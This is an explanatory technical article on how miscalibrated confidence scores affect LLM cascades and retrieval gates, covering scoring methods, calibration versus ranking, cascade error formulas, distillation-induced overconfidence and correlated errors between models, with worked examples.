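# How miscalibrated confidence signals propagate through cascades and retrieval pipelines

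## Cascades, retrieval gates and the confidence scores they act on

A confidence score estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Many systems act on these scores automatically. For example, a system may send a question to a cheap model first and run an expensive one only if the cheap model's score is too low. Other systems use the score to decide whether to look something up before answering, or which answer to use when several models give different ones. This saves money, and it works as long as high scores go with right answers. When they don't, the system keeps wrong answers and pays for help with questions it had already got right.

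A cascade is a chain of models, cheapest first, in which a question moves to the next model when the current model's confidence seems too low. Passing a question up the chain is called escalation, or "deferral" in some papers. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes cascading from routing, where a router picks one model from the question alone. A cascade already has an answer when it decides whether to escalate, and the confidence score usually comes from that answer. Cascades of simpler classifiers are older, but the design for commercial language models goes back to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which matched GPT-4, the best single model at the time, at up to 98% lower cost.

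Cascades still save money now that those prices are out of date. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks and compared each with the best single model available for the same budget. Two-model cascades were more accurate by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score.

### One question and the gates it meets

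*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives the example question "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" The answer is Sinclair Lewis. A tempting wrong answer is Upton Sinclair, another American novelist of the same period.

In a two-model cascade, the small model first returns an answer and a confidence score, and the system compares the score with a threshold. Any point where a score and a threshold decide what happens next is a gate, and this one is the escalation gate. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines its rule this way: the system keeps the small model's answer if c(q) ≥ λ and otherwise sends the question to the second model, where c(q) is the confidence on question q and λ is the threshold.

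Suppose λ is 0.8. If the small model answers "Sinclair Lewis" with a score of 0.91, the system keeps the answer. If it answers "Upton Sinclair" with a score of 0.55, the question goes to the large model, which answers from scratch. If it answers "Upton Sinclair" with a score of 0.91, the system makes a confident error, because the wrong answer passes the gate. No later model checks these errors, so the error rate of the whole cascade can't fall below the rate at which they occur. In Bouchard's cascade the last model always answers, whereas in the design of Wu and colleagues the last model also has a threshold, and the system drops the question if the score falls below it.

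Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents from a collection and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. Fetching takes time and lengthens the prompt, so some systems do it only when the model seems unable to answer from memory. In the procedure of Xie and colleagues, the model first answers from memory, and that answer gets a score. At the retrieval gate, the system returns the answer if its score is at or above the threshold. Otherwise, a retriever searches the collection for candidate documents. Many pipelines then use a reranker, a slower component that rescores and reorders the candidates, and a cut-off on its relevance scores can determine which documents enter the prompt. The model answers again with the documents in the prompt, and this second answer gets its own score.

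The last gate is easy to overlook because it has no fixed threshold. Xie and colleagues return whichever of the two answers has the higher score, so the answer after retrieval has to beat the score of the answer from memory. For example, suppose the retrieval threshold is 0.8 and a model answers "Upton Sinclair" from memory at 0.70. The system searches and finds a page on Sinclair Lewis, and the model now answers correctly, but at 0.65. The user still gets "Upton Sinclair" because the wrong answer has the higher score.

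### Where the scores come from and what they cost

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The cheapest scores summarise these probabilities. Say an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95. Their product is 0.51, but a product shrinks with every further token, so long answers would look doubtful just for being long. The geometric mean corrects for length and comes to 0.80. The minimum, 0.60, picks out the shakiest token. The margin is the average gap between the likeliest token and the runner-up at each position; with runners-up at 0.05, 0.35 and 0.02, it is 0.68. (Bouchard first rescales the probabilities of the leading candidates so that they sum to one, which shifts the figure a little.)

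Entropy accounts for more of the alternative tokens. For the K most likely tokens at a position, with probabilities p rescaled to sum to 1, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p. H is zero when one token holds all the probability and log K when all K are equally likely, so 1 − H/log K gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Bouchard uses either the average or the minimum of this confidence over the answer.

The three-token answer therefore has a confidence of 0.51, 0.60, 0.68 or 0.80, depending on the formula. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 keeps the answer if it uses the geometric mean (0.80) and escalates it if it uses any of the other three, so a threshold can only be interpreted alongside the formula used to compute the score.

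Scores of this kind need no extra model call, since the probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer. They do depend on what the provider discloses. Bouchard could get the fifteen most likely tokens from some services but only five for the Llama models. The scores also mix doubt about the answer with doubt about how to word it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" compete for probability although both are right. Their largest models produced well-calibrated probabilities when choosing among lettered options, where this competition disappears.

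For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model rate its own answer. The system shows the model the answer it produced, and the score, P(True), is the probability the model then assigns to that answer being true. Xie and colleagues use a short version. They append "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", read the probabilities of the two words at the next position, and divide the first by their sum. With 0.72 on Yes and 0.08 on No, the score is 0.90. On trivia questions, the division raised the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one from 0.52, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.78 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but it changed nothing for GLM-4 9B. The method requires a second pass that reads the question and answer and writes one token. Its weakness, which Kadavath and colleagues observed, is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

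A third option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number in plain text. Moslem and Kelleher separate one-step prompts, which request the answer and the confidence together, from two-step prompts, which ask for the confidence afterwards. Either method adds only a few tokens or one more call, and works with any chat interface, including those that hide token probabilities. In small models, however, the stated confidence is unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that token entropy from a single pass separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. This is a problem for cascades, because models of about this size usually handle queries first.

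Larger models do better, but not uniformly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In the study's clean condition, its answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5 in the same band and condition, and 95% of its answers were right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested stated confidence in fifteen frontier models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A strong model is not necessarily well calibrated, so an operator has to check the particular model in use.

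The last common method estimates confidence from how consistently the model answers, rather than from what it reports. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and uses the share of matching answers as the score. If seven out of ten answers are "Sinclair Lewis", the score is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping answers that imply each other, so that "Lewis" and "Sinclair Lewis" count as the same answer, and computing the entropy over the groups.

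Repeated sampling is the expensive method, and in a cascade it can cost more than it saves. At the prices Bouchard used, a million questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, cost $12.40 with the cheapest model in the pool and $79.90 with the most accurate. Ten full calls per question to the cheapest model would cost $124, more than sending every question straight to the most accurate one. On competition mathematics, where the two models cost about $60 and $1,400, ten calls to the cheapest would cost less than half as much as one call to the most accurate. Some providers bill the prompt only once for several samples, which lowers the cost of sampling. Bouchard left out repeated sampling and after-the-fact stated confidence because of their cost. Xie and colleagues add that sampling is less informative for models whose training has concentrated their probability on a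 few answers, since the samples will agree whether or not they are right.

An operator with labelled data can also train a separate scorer. Chen and colleagues used DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any in their chain, to predict whether an answer was correct from the question and the answer. Others train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and so requires access to its weights. Moslem and Kelleher cite a comparison of eight methods on small models in which probes and token-probability scores beat stated confidence.

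### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways, calibration and ranking ability. Calibrated scores match accuracy, so answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Scores with good ranking ability tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever their exact values. The ten invented answers below each have an original score and a rescaled score, which halves the original's distance from 1, so 0.90 becomes 0.95 and 0.40 becomes 0.70.

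| Answer | Outcome | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.950 |
| 3 | right | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 4 | right | 0.82 | 0.910 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.68 | 0.840 |
| 6 | right | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.62 | 0.810 |
| 8 | right | 0.40 | 0.700 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.650 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.13 | 0.565 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Kadavath and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both use ten groups of equal size; for ten answers, two groups of five will have to do. Answers 1 to 5 have an average original score of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.04. Answers 6 to 10 average 0.42 with an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.02. The ECE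 is 0.03, which is very good. (With so few answers it is also very noisy, and real estimates need hundreds at least.)

AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 meaning chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Answers 1 to 4 each score higher than all four wrong answers, which accounts for 16 pairs. Answer 6 scores higher than three wrong answers and answer 8 higher than two, so the right answer scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875.

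Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC is still 0.875. The ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.215 because the two groups' average confidence is now 0.92 and 0.71, while their accuracies are still 0.80 and 0.40. With the original scores, a gate at 0.8 keeps answers 1 to 4, all of them right, and escalates the other six questions. With the rescaled scores, it keeps answers 1 to 7, two of them wrong, and escalates three.

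Scores can also be calibrated but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers get a score of 0.6, which is their overall accuracy, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is 0.5, and the gate keeps either every answer or none.

Real models show the same split between ranking and calibration. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, Xie and colleagues measured similar AUROCs for Qwen3 4B (0.809) and GLM-4 9B (0.827), but their ECEs were 0.182 and 0.016. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates ranked the conjectures with an AUROC of 0.714, even though the set included only those the model had given at least a 50% chance, a narrow range that makes ranking harder.

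### Fixed thresholds and fixed escalation rates

A gate does not strictly need calibrated scores, because its threshold can be adjusted to suit the scores it receives. On the rescaled scores in the table, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the same four answers that 0.8 kept on the originals. Thresholds in working cascades often differ widely from the accuracy they deliver. For example, one three-model chain that Chen and colleagues tuned accepted the first model's answer at scores above 0.96 and the second model's at scores above 0.37.

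A fixed threshold works as intended only while the scores keep the meaning they had when it was set. Wu and colleagues use a procedure from Jung and colleagues (2025) that shows this dependence. The operator collects questions with known answers and picks a tolerable error rate α. Starting at 0.999 and stepping down, the procedure counts the answers that each threshold would keep and the errors among them, computes an upper bound on the true error rate, and accepts a threshold when the bound is no higher than α. The kept answers then have an error rate of at most α, with a probability that the operator also chooses. The procedure doesn't require calibrated scores, but it does assume that later questions and scores resemble those in the collection. If the scores had shifted overnight from the table's third column to its fourth, the guarantee would no longer have held, and the only visible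 sign would have been a smaller bill for the large model.

A fixed escalation rate avoids the problem by using only the order of the scores. If the operator escalates the lowest-scoring 60% of answers, these are answers 5 to 10 in the table under either set of scores, because rescaling that preserves the order doesn't change the decision. How much the gate improves on escalating the same share of questions at random then depends on how well the scores rank the answers. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to random escalation. In Bouchard's cascades the first model's scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80, so the rankings were useful but imperfect.

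The difference between the two kinds of gate matters in practice when scores bunch at the extremes. Xie and colleagues ran their retrieval gate on Qwen3 4B as released and raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The share of questions that triggered a search rose only from 25.0% to 30.6%, because most scores lay close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning on the same kinds of task, the same change in threshold raised the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. They attribute the extreme scores to reinforcement learning, which pushes probability towards whatever earns reward. Their comparison only partly supports this. A further round of reinforcement learning slightly lowered the ECE, from 0.163 to 0.135, but the released model had already been through such training, so there was no baseline without it.

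No threshold in that range would make the released model search on half of all questions. An operator could instead sort the scores and search on the lower half, provided that the scores still differ in their later decimals. Token probabilities usually differ enough for this, but stated confidences are often tied. If nearly every answer comes back with a confidence of 98, the lower half depends mostly on how the sorting routine orders ties.

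A fixed escalation rate, however, does not guarantee any particular error rate. Escalating the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence in the table leaves two wrong answers among the seven kept, and the gate would still keep 70% of answers if the questions became twice as hard.

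## Confident errors as a limit on cascade accuracy

Four numbers determine the error rate of a two-model cascade: the small model's accuracy (q), the large model's error rate (u), and the shares of the small model's wrong answers (s) and right answers (f) that the gate escalates. A good gate has a high s and a low f, but raising the threshold tends to raise both.

Each question falls into one of four cases. If the small model is right and the gate keeps its answer, there is no error. If the small model is right and the gate escalates anyway, the large model answers instead and is wrong with probability u, so a right answer can turn into a wrong one (a harm). If the small model is wrong and the gate escalates, the large model usually turns the wrong answer into a right one (a rescue), but again it fails with probability u. If the small model is wrong and the gate keeps the answer, the result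 is a confident error. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, adds up the four cases:

E = (1−q)(1−s) + u[qf + (1−q)s]

The first term is the rate of confident errors. The bracket is the escalation rate e, and multiplying it by u gives the errors the large model makes on the questions it receives.

Suppose that the small model is right 80% of the time, the gate escalates 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones, and the large model is wrong 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions:

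| Small model | Gate | Questions | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | keeps | 680 | 0 |
| right | escalates | 120 | 12 |
| wrong | keeps | 80 | 80 |
| wrong | escalates | 120 | 12 |

The cascade gets 104 questions wrong, an error rate of 10.4%. A large model that never made a mistake would remove only 24 of those errors, so the rate can't fall below 8% at this threshold. Halving the large model's error rate to 5% lowers the cascade's error rate to 9.2%. Catching 80% of the small model's errors instead of 60%, with f and the large model unchanged, lowers it to 6.8%.

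The cascade in this example is slightly less accurate than the large model alone, which would get 100 questions wrong. The gate kept 760 answers, of which 80 were wrong, an error rate of 10.5% compared with the large model's 10%. A cascade is more accurate than its large model only when the kept answers contain fewer errors than the large model would have made on the same questions.

An operator can always lower the 8% by raising the threshold, but the added cost depends on how the confident errors score. A small increase is enough to escalate errors that score just above the threshold. Catching errors that score near the top means escalating most of the correct answers too. At the extreme, the gate escalates everything, and the operator pays to run both models but gets only the second model's accuracy.

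### When a cascade is worth running

Ahuja turns the formula into a test that an operator can apply before tuning anything. Let κ be the cost of one call to the small model divided by the cost of one escalation. The small model runs on every question and the large model on a share e, so the cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the large model when e < 1 − κ. The operator also decides how much extra error δ to accept beyond the large model's own, so E must be at most u + δ. Let e_q be the lowest escalation rate that achieves this. Some threshold meets both conditions if and only if κ < 1 − e_q.

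In the example, an escalation rate of 24% is enough if the tolerance is one percentage point. The cascade is therefore worth running if a call to the small model costs less than 76% as much as an escalation.

e_q depends on how good the score is. A score with no information escalates right and wrong answers at the same rate, so it has to escalate 90% of questions to get within one point of the large model. The cascade then saves money only if κ is below 0.10. A perfect score escalates only errors and needs to escalate just 10% of questions, so the cascade saves money up to a κ of 0.90, the limit for any score. For the cheapest and most accurate models in Bouchard's pool, κ was about 0.16 on MMLU and 0.04 on competition mathematics.

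Repeated sampling multiplies κ by the number of samples. Ahuja works through an example in which a small model is right 60% of the time, a large model is wrong 5% of the time, the tolerance is two points, and an escalation costs thirty times as much as a small call. The operator can then afford between 2 and 20 samples per question, depending on how much the samples improve the score. If the operator already owns the hardware, an escalation might cost a thousand times as much as a local call, and the range becomes 57 to 653. At that ratio, cost rules out very little, and the number of questions that stay on the small model depends on the quality of the score.

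The argument is mathematical, and Ahuja reports no experiments. It also assumes that the large model is as accurate on escalated questions as on the rest. Questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a large one too, and Ahuja shows that a higher u on escalated questions shrinks the range in which a cascade is worthwhile, so the condition is optimistic.

### Why a less accurate model can make a better first stage

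Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, write the error rate in a form that doesn't need this assumption:

E = (1−p)·e_small + p·e_large + Cov(D, large model wrong) − Cov(D, small model wrong)

Here p is the escalation rate, e_small and e_large are the models' error rates over all questions, and D is 1 when the gate escalates and 0 when it keeps the answer. The first two terms give the error rate the cascade would have if the gate escalated a random share p of questions. The last term measures how much the gate concentrates its escalations on the small model's errors. In the notation of the four cases, it equals q(1−q)(s−f), so it is zero when the gate escalates right and wrong answers at the same rate.

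In the example, escalating a random 24% of questions gives an error rate of 17.6%. The covariance between escalation and the small model's errors is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.45, or 7.2 points, and subtracting it gives 10.4% again. The covariance between escalation and the large model's errors is zero here only because the example assumes a constant u. It becomes positive when the gate tends to escalate questions that the large model also gets wrong, but Zellinger and Thomson argue that in practice it is much smaller than the covariance with the small model's errors.

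This form shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing the first model. Suppose a second small model is right only 75% of the time, but its gate catches 80% of its errors with the same f of 0.15. Its cascade has an error rate of 8.1%, compared with 10.4% for the more accurate small model's cascade, although it escalates 31% of questions instead of 24%.

Zellinger and Thomson built three cascades that started with Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-4.1 and ended in Qwen3 235B. They used P(True) as the confidence score, set the thresholds on 250 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and tested on another 250. They compared systems by running cost plus a fixed price for each mistake. Ignoring delay, sending every question straight to Qwen3 was generally better than using a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10.

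The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which outperformed Qwen3 at prices of up to $10,000 per mistake. At that price, one extra mistake outweighs the running costs of the whole test, so the cascade can hardly have made more mistakes than Qwen3 alone. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate by itself than Llama 3.3 70B, but its advantage was that its P(True) scores were better at identifying its own errors. It also had the highest covariance of the three first-stage models.

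One problem with this result is that Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers. If it tends to accept certain wrong answers, it will probably do so both when scoring its confidence and when grading, which will make its confidence look better than it is. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small, because the grader saw the reference answer and the confidence prompt did not include it. They also used only questions with numeric answers, which leave a grader little room for judgement. I think this makes a large bias unlikely, but with 250 questions and a single grader, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The algebra holds either way, so an operator choosing a first model should compare the candidates' covariances as well as their accuracies.

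### Tasks where confidence fails and where it works

The same gate can work on one task and fail on another. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a confidence gate on three multiple-choice tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. In each of three open model families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), they paired a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a larger one of 3 to 4 billion. The gate escalated the half of the questions with the smallest margins between the two most likely answer options. They compared this with escalating a random half.

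The gate beat random escalation by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on topic classification, depending on the model family. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, its results ranged from 1.0 point worse than random escalation to 1.1 points better. Only the 1.1-point gain, for Llama 3.2, was statistically distinguishable from zero.

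Confident errors were very common on this last test. In the most confident fifth of each model's answers, the small Qwen3 model was wrong 63% of the time, Gemma 3 77% and Llama 3.2 86%. These rates are high partly because the test was hard, with overall error rates of 79%, 84% and 85%. High confidence therefore helped identify correct answers for Qwen3, helped less for Gemma 3 and did not help for Llama 3.2, whose most confident answers were slightly worse than its average. A gate that kept only the top fifth and escalated the rest would still accept wrong answers to 13% to 17% of all questions, before counting the larger model's mistakes.

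With perfect knowledge of which questions to escalate, the cascades would have reached 33% to 36% accuracy at the same escalation rate, but the confidence gate reached only 20% to 25%. Qwen3's scores contained some information about which answers were right, yet its gate did no better than random. Its low scores helped identify errors, but not which of those errors the larger model could fix.

The gate also escalated questions at different rates across languages. When Hossen and colleagues ranked questions from all four languages together, an average of 44% of English questions went to the larger model, against 51% to 53% for the other languages. The gap between the most and least escalated languages was largest for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, at 30 points. Ahuja expects small models to escalate more often for people whose language they handle badly. These averages are consistent with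 that, although Bangla was the least escalated language in three of the nine combinations of task and model family. Giving every language the same escalation rate raised accuracy by 1.35 points in English and lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the others. So the common ranking had left some English errors with the small model that the larger model could have corrected.

Burleigh (2026) found in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* that confidence did separate the hard cases. Burleigh, of the education provider Khan Academy, had small models judge whether a student in a conversation about a maths problem had met a given criterion, then state their confidence from 0 to 100. The majority view of three expert annotators counted as the right answer for each of the 2,100 judgements. The AUROC was 0.857 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for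 Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Haiku's average confidence was 0.91 when the annotators all agreed and 0.83 on the harder cases, where they were split.

A cascade from Haiku to the larger Claude Opus 4.6 escalated only 7% of the judgements and cost 76% less than Opus alone. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the annotators corrected for chance, was 0.802, compared with 0.819 for Opus. The cascade did well largely because Haiku was already nearly as good as Opus. Haiku's kappa without escalation was 0.783, so the cascade closed about half of a small gap. Haiku made about 174 errors and the gate escalated 139 judgements, so at least 35 confident errors were not escalated. They did little harm because Opus was not much more accurate, disagreeing with the annotators on 7.1% of judgements, against 8.3% for Haiku.

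In the Gemini cascade, Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, and 87% of its judgements were at 0.99 or above. Burleigh tried no threshold higher than 0.99, so none of the settings could catch the errors among those judgements. The cascade's kappa was 0.783, against 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, and it was the only one of the three cascades with a statistically detectable loss.

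Burleigh used commercial models that were right about 90% of the time on a narrow task (four maths items), while Hossen and colleagues used very small open models that got most answers wrong on the reasoning test. The studies also used different confidence scores, and it is hard to say which of these differences matters most. In both studies, though, the gate's usefulness varied so much between models that an operator couldn't have predicted it from the task alone.

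### How distillation can leave a small model certain and wrong

Developers often train small models by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. If the teacher's output includes a confidence, the student learns to reproduce that too, even though it reflects the teacher's ability. For example, if a teacher is right 95% of the time and states a confidence of 0.95, its student may be right only 70% of the time and still state 0.95.

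Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, analyse a version of this in which teacher and student are the same model, but the student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given extra material, such as a worked solution or feedback from a checker. They prove that if the extra material makes the teacher more likely to be right, the teacher's chance of success is on average higher than the student's, so it is the wrong target for the student's confidence. The extra material also makes the teacher's output more predictable, and training pushes the student's token probabilities towards the same low entropy, although the student lacks the information that justified it. By the same reasoning, a small student of a larger teacher would inherit too much confidence, but they did not test that case.

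Zhang and colleagues ran two distillation methods on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B with science questions and tool-use tasks. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between the two shrank each time. On the science questions, for example, one method raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 89.7% to 97.2% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%, which narrowed the gap from 59 points to 48. Zhang and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence, but by their own figures the models were badly overconfident before distillation and somewhat better calibrated after it.

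For a gate, the greater certainty can matter more than the smaller gap. After the same method, Qwen3-8B was right on 68% of the tool-use tasks, with an average confidence of 0.996. At that average, at most about 4% of its answers can score 0.9 or lower, so a gate at 0.9 would keep at least 28 wrong answers in every 100 tasks, however good the large model was. The confidence scores also ranked the answers less well. The chance that a right answer had a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, mostly because nearly all the scores were tied, though under the same method this chance rose in two of the four combinations of model and task.

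### Two ways to train better confidence

Zhang and colleagues propose basing the student's confidence targets on its own accuracy and leaving the rest of the distillation unchanged, so the student still learns its reasoning from the teacher. For each training question, the student answers several times without the extra material (eight times is enough), and a checker marks the answers. The share of correct answers becomes the target confidence, which replaces the confidence both at the end of the student's answer and in the teacher's extra material.

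On the tool-use tasks, this lowered Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 0.996 to 0.699, close to its accuracy of 70.6%. The chance that a right answer scored strictly higher than a wrong one rose from 0.085 to 0.555. Accuracy was about the same or better in most comparisons. But the correction was uneven. On science questions, the same version of Qwen3-8B became underconfident by 12 points, while Olmo-3-7B trained with the other distillation method stayed overconfident by 23. When Zhang and colleagues trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, expected calibration error was 0.358, better than ordinary distillation's 0.599 but still poor. They leave cascade tests to future work.

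This approach has a weakness for gates, since every answer to a question gets the same target. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right and wrong answers all get a target of 0.6. The model learns which questions are hard for it, but not which of its answers to a question are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CalibSFT, which averages the success rate with the outcome of the particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In this example, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The model trains on the confidence of all answers but only on the reasoning of right ones, so that it learns to give its wrong answers lower confidence without learning to repeat them.

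Wang and colleagues designed CalibSFT to come before reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence. Such training can only reward or penalise confidence values that the model produces. Before this training, the three open models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 to fewer than 5% of their answers, including the wrong ones. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with such a reward but without CalibSFT, its calibration improved but its AUROC did not. The model had moved between a few high confidence values without learning to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

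CalibSFT is less useful for a gate when no reinforcement learning follows it. Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematical and eight general reasoning benchmarks. On mathematics, CalibSFT alone cut the ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.799. On general reasoning, it cut the ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. A gate with a fixed escalation rate would therefore have chosen which general reasoning questions to escalate less accurately after this training, even though the calibration error had nearly halved.

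Adding reinforcement learning fixed this. With all five methods that Wang and colleagues tried, starting from CalibSFT instead of the original model gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC on both groups of benchmarks, and accuracy also rose slightly. On general reasoning, however, the AUROC gains were only 0.01 to 0.05, and even the best combination reached only 0.739. Both training methods also require access to the model's weights and, in their standard form, questions with checkable answers, so operators who rent the small model through an interface that only returns text can't use them.

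## How often small and large models make the same mistakes

A better confidence score lets a cascade escalate more of the small model's errors, but escalating an error only helps if the large model gets the question right. That is less likely if the two models' errors are correlated, meaning that both models get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent.

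### Measuring shared mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, counting agreement as both right or both wrong. If each model were right on only half the questions, they would agree on 50%.

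Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means complete overlap.

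For example, suppose a small and a large model answer 100 questions with four options each:

| Small model | Large model | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 62 |
| right | wrong | 8 |
| wrong | right | 18 |
| wrong | wrong, same answer | 9 |
| wrong | wrong, different answer | 3 |

The small model is right on 70 of 100 questions and the large one on 80. Both are right or both are wrong on 74 questions, compared with an expected 62 if their errors were independent, so k is 0.12/0.38, or 0.32. The large model is also wrong on 12 of the 30 questions the small model misses. That 40% error rate is twice its overall rate and matters most for escalation.

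Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer each model chose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes only the questions that both models got wrong and measures how often their wrong answers match. In the example, they match on 9 of 12 questions, a rate of 0.75. Random choice among three wrong options would give 0.33.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the same formula as error consistency but count two models as agreeing only if they give the same answer. In the example, observed agreement falls to 71%. Expected agreement is the chance that both are right (0.7 × 0.8) plus the chance that both are wrong with the same answer (0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 3), or 58%. Their measure, CAPA, is therefore (0.71 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.31. If only 4 of the 12 pairs of wrong answers had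 matched, CAPA would be 0.19 and Kim and colleagues' rate would be 0.33, but error consistency would still be 0.32.

Kim and colleagues' rate does not depend on how often both models fail. Two models that were both wrong on only 4 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 3 of them would also score 0.75, although the large model would correct far more of the small model's errors. Matching wrong answers matter more in systems that compare models' answers, such as by voting or treating agreement as a sign of confidence.

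When the models' probabilities are available, Goel and colleagues use them instead of the chosen answers. Observed agreement is then the probability that two answers match when one is drawn at random from each model's distribution. A model that splits two options 51 to 49 therefore counts as similar to one that splits them 49 to 51, even though their top answers differ. The drawback is that CAPA also rises with certainty. A model that puts 0.7 on its first choice and 0.1 on each of three others, and is right 70% of the time, scores only 0.26 against an exact copy of itself. A model that puts all its probability on one option scores 1 against its copy.

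### Results from two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues collected answers from two public leaderboards, one run by HuggingFace, a platform for sharing models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford. The HuggingFace questions mostly have ten options and the HELM questions have four. A regression then estimated how far a pair's rate of matching wrong answers changes with the characteristics of the two models:

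| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Matching rate if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average matching rate | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Change if the models share a company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Change if they share a base architecture | +0.076 | not available |
| Change if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy | +0.050 | +0.136 |
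| Change if one is a standard deviation above and the other below | −0.02 | −0.03 |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict. The last row is closest to a cascade, which pairs a weak model with a strong one. Such pairs share wrong answers slightly less often than average, but still far more often than chance. On HuggingFace, the rate of shared wrong answers also fell by about 0.02 for each standard deviation of difference in size.

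Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. On those questions, a cascade or voting system built from this pair would have practically one set of answers.

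The pattern was similar outside multiple choice. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the models' ratings with their own for 450 pairs of résumé and job. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no statistically detectable difference. The human ratings are subjective, so some of the shared differences may be reasonable disagreements with the raters.

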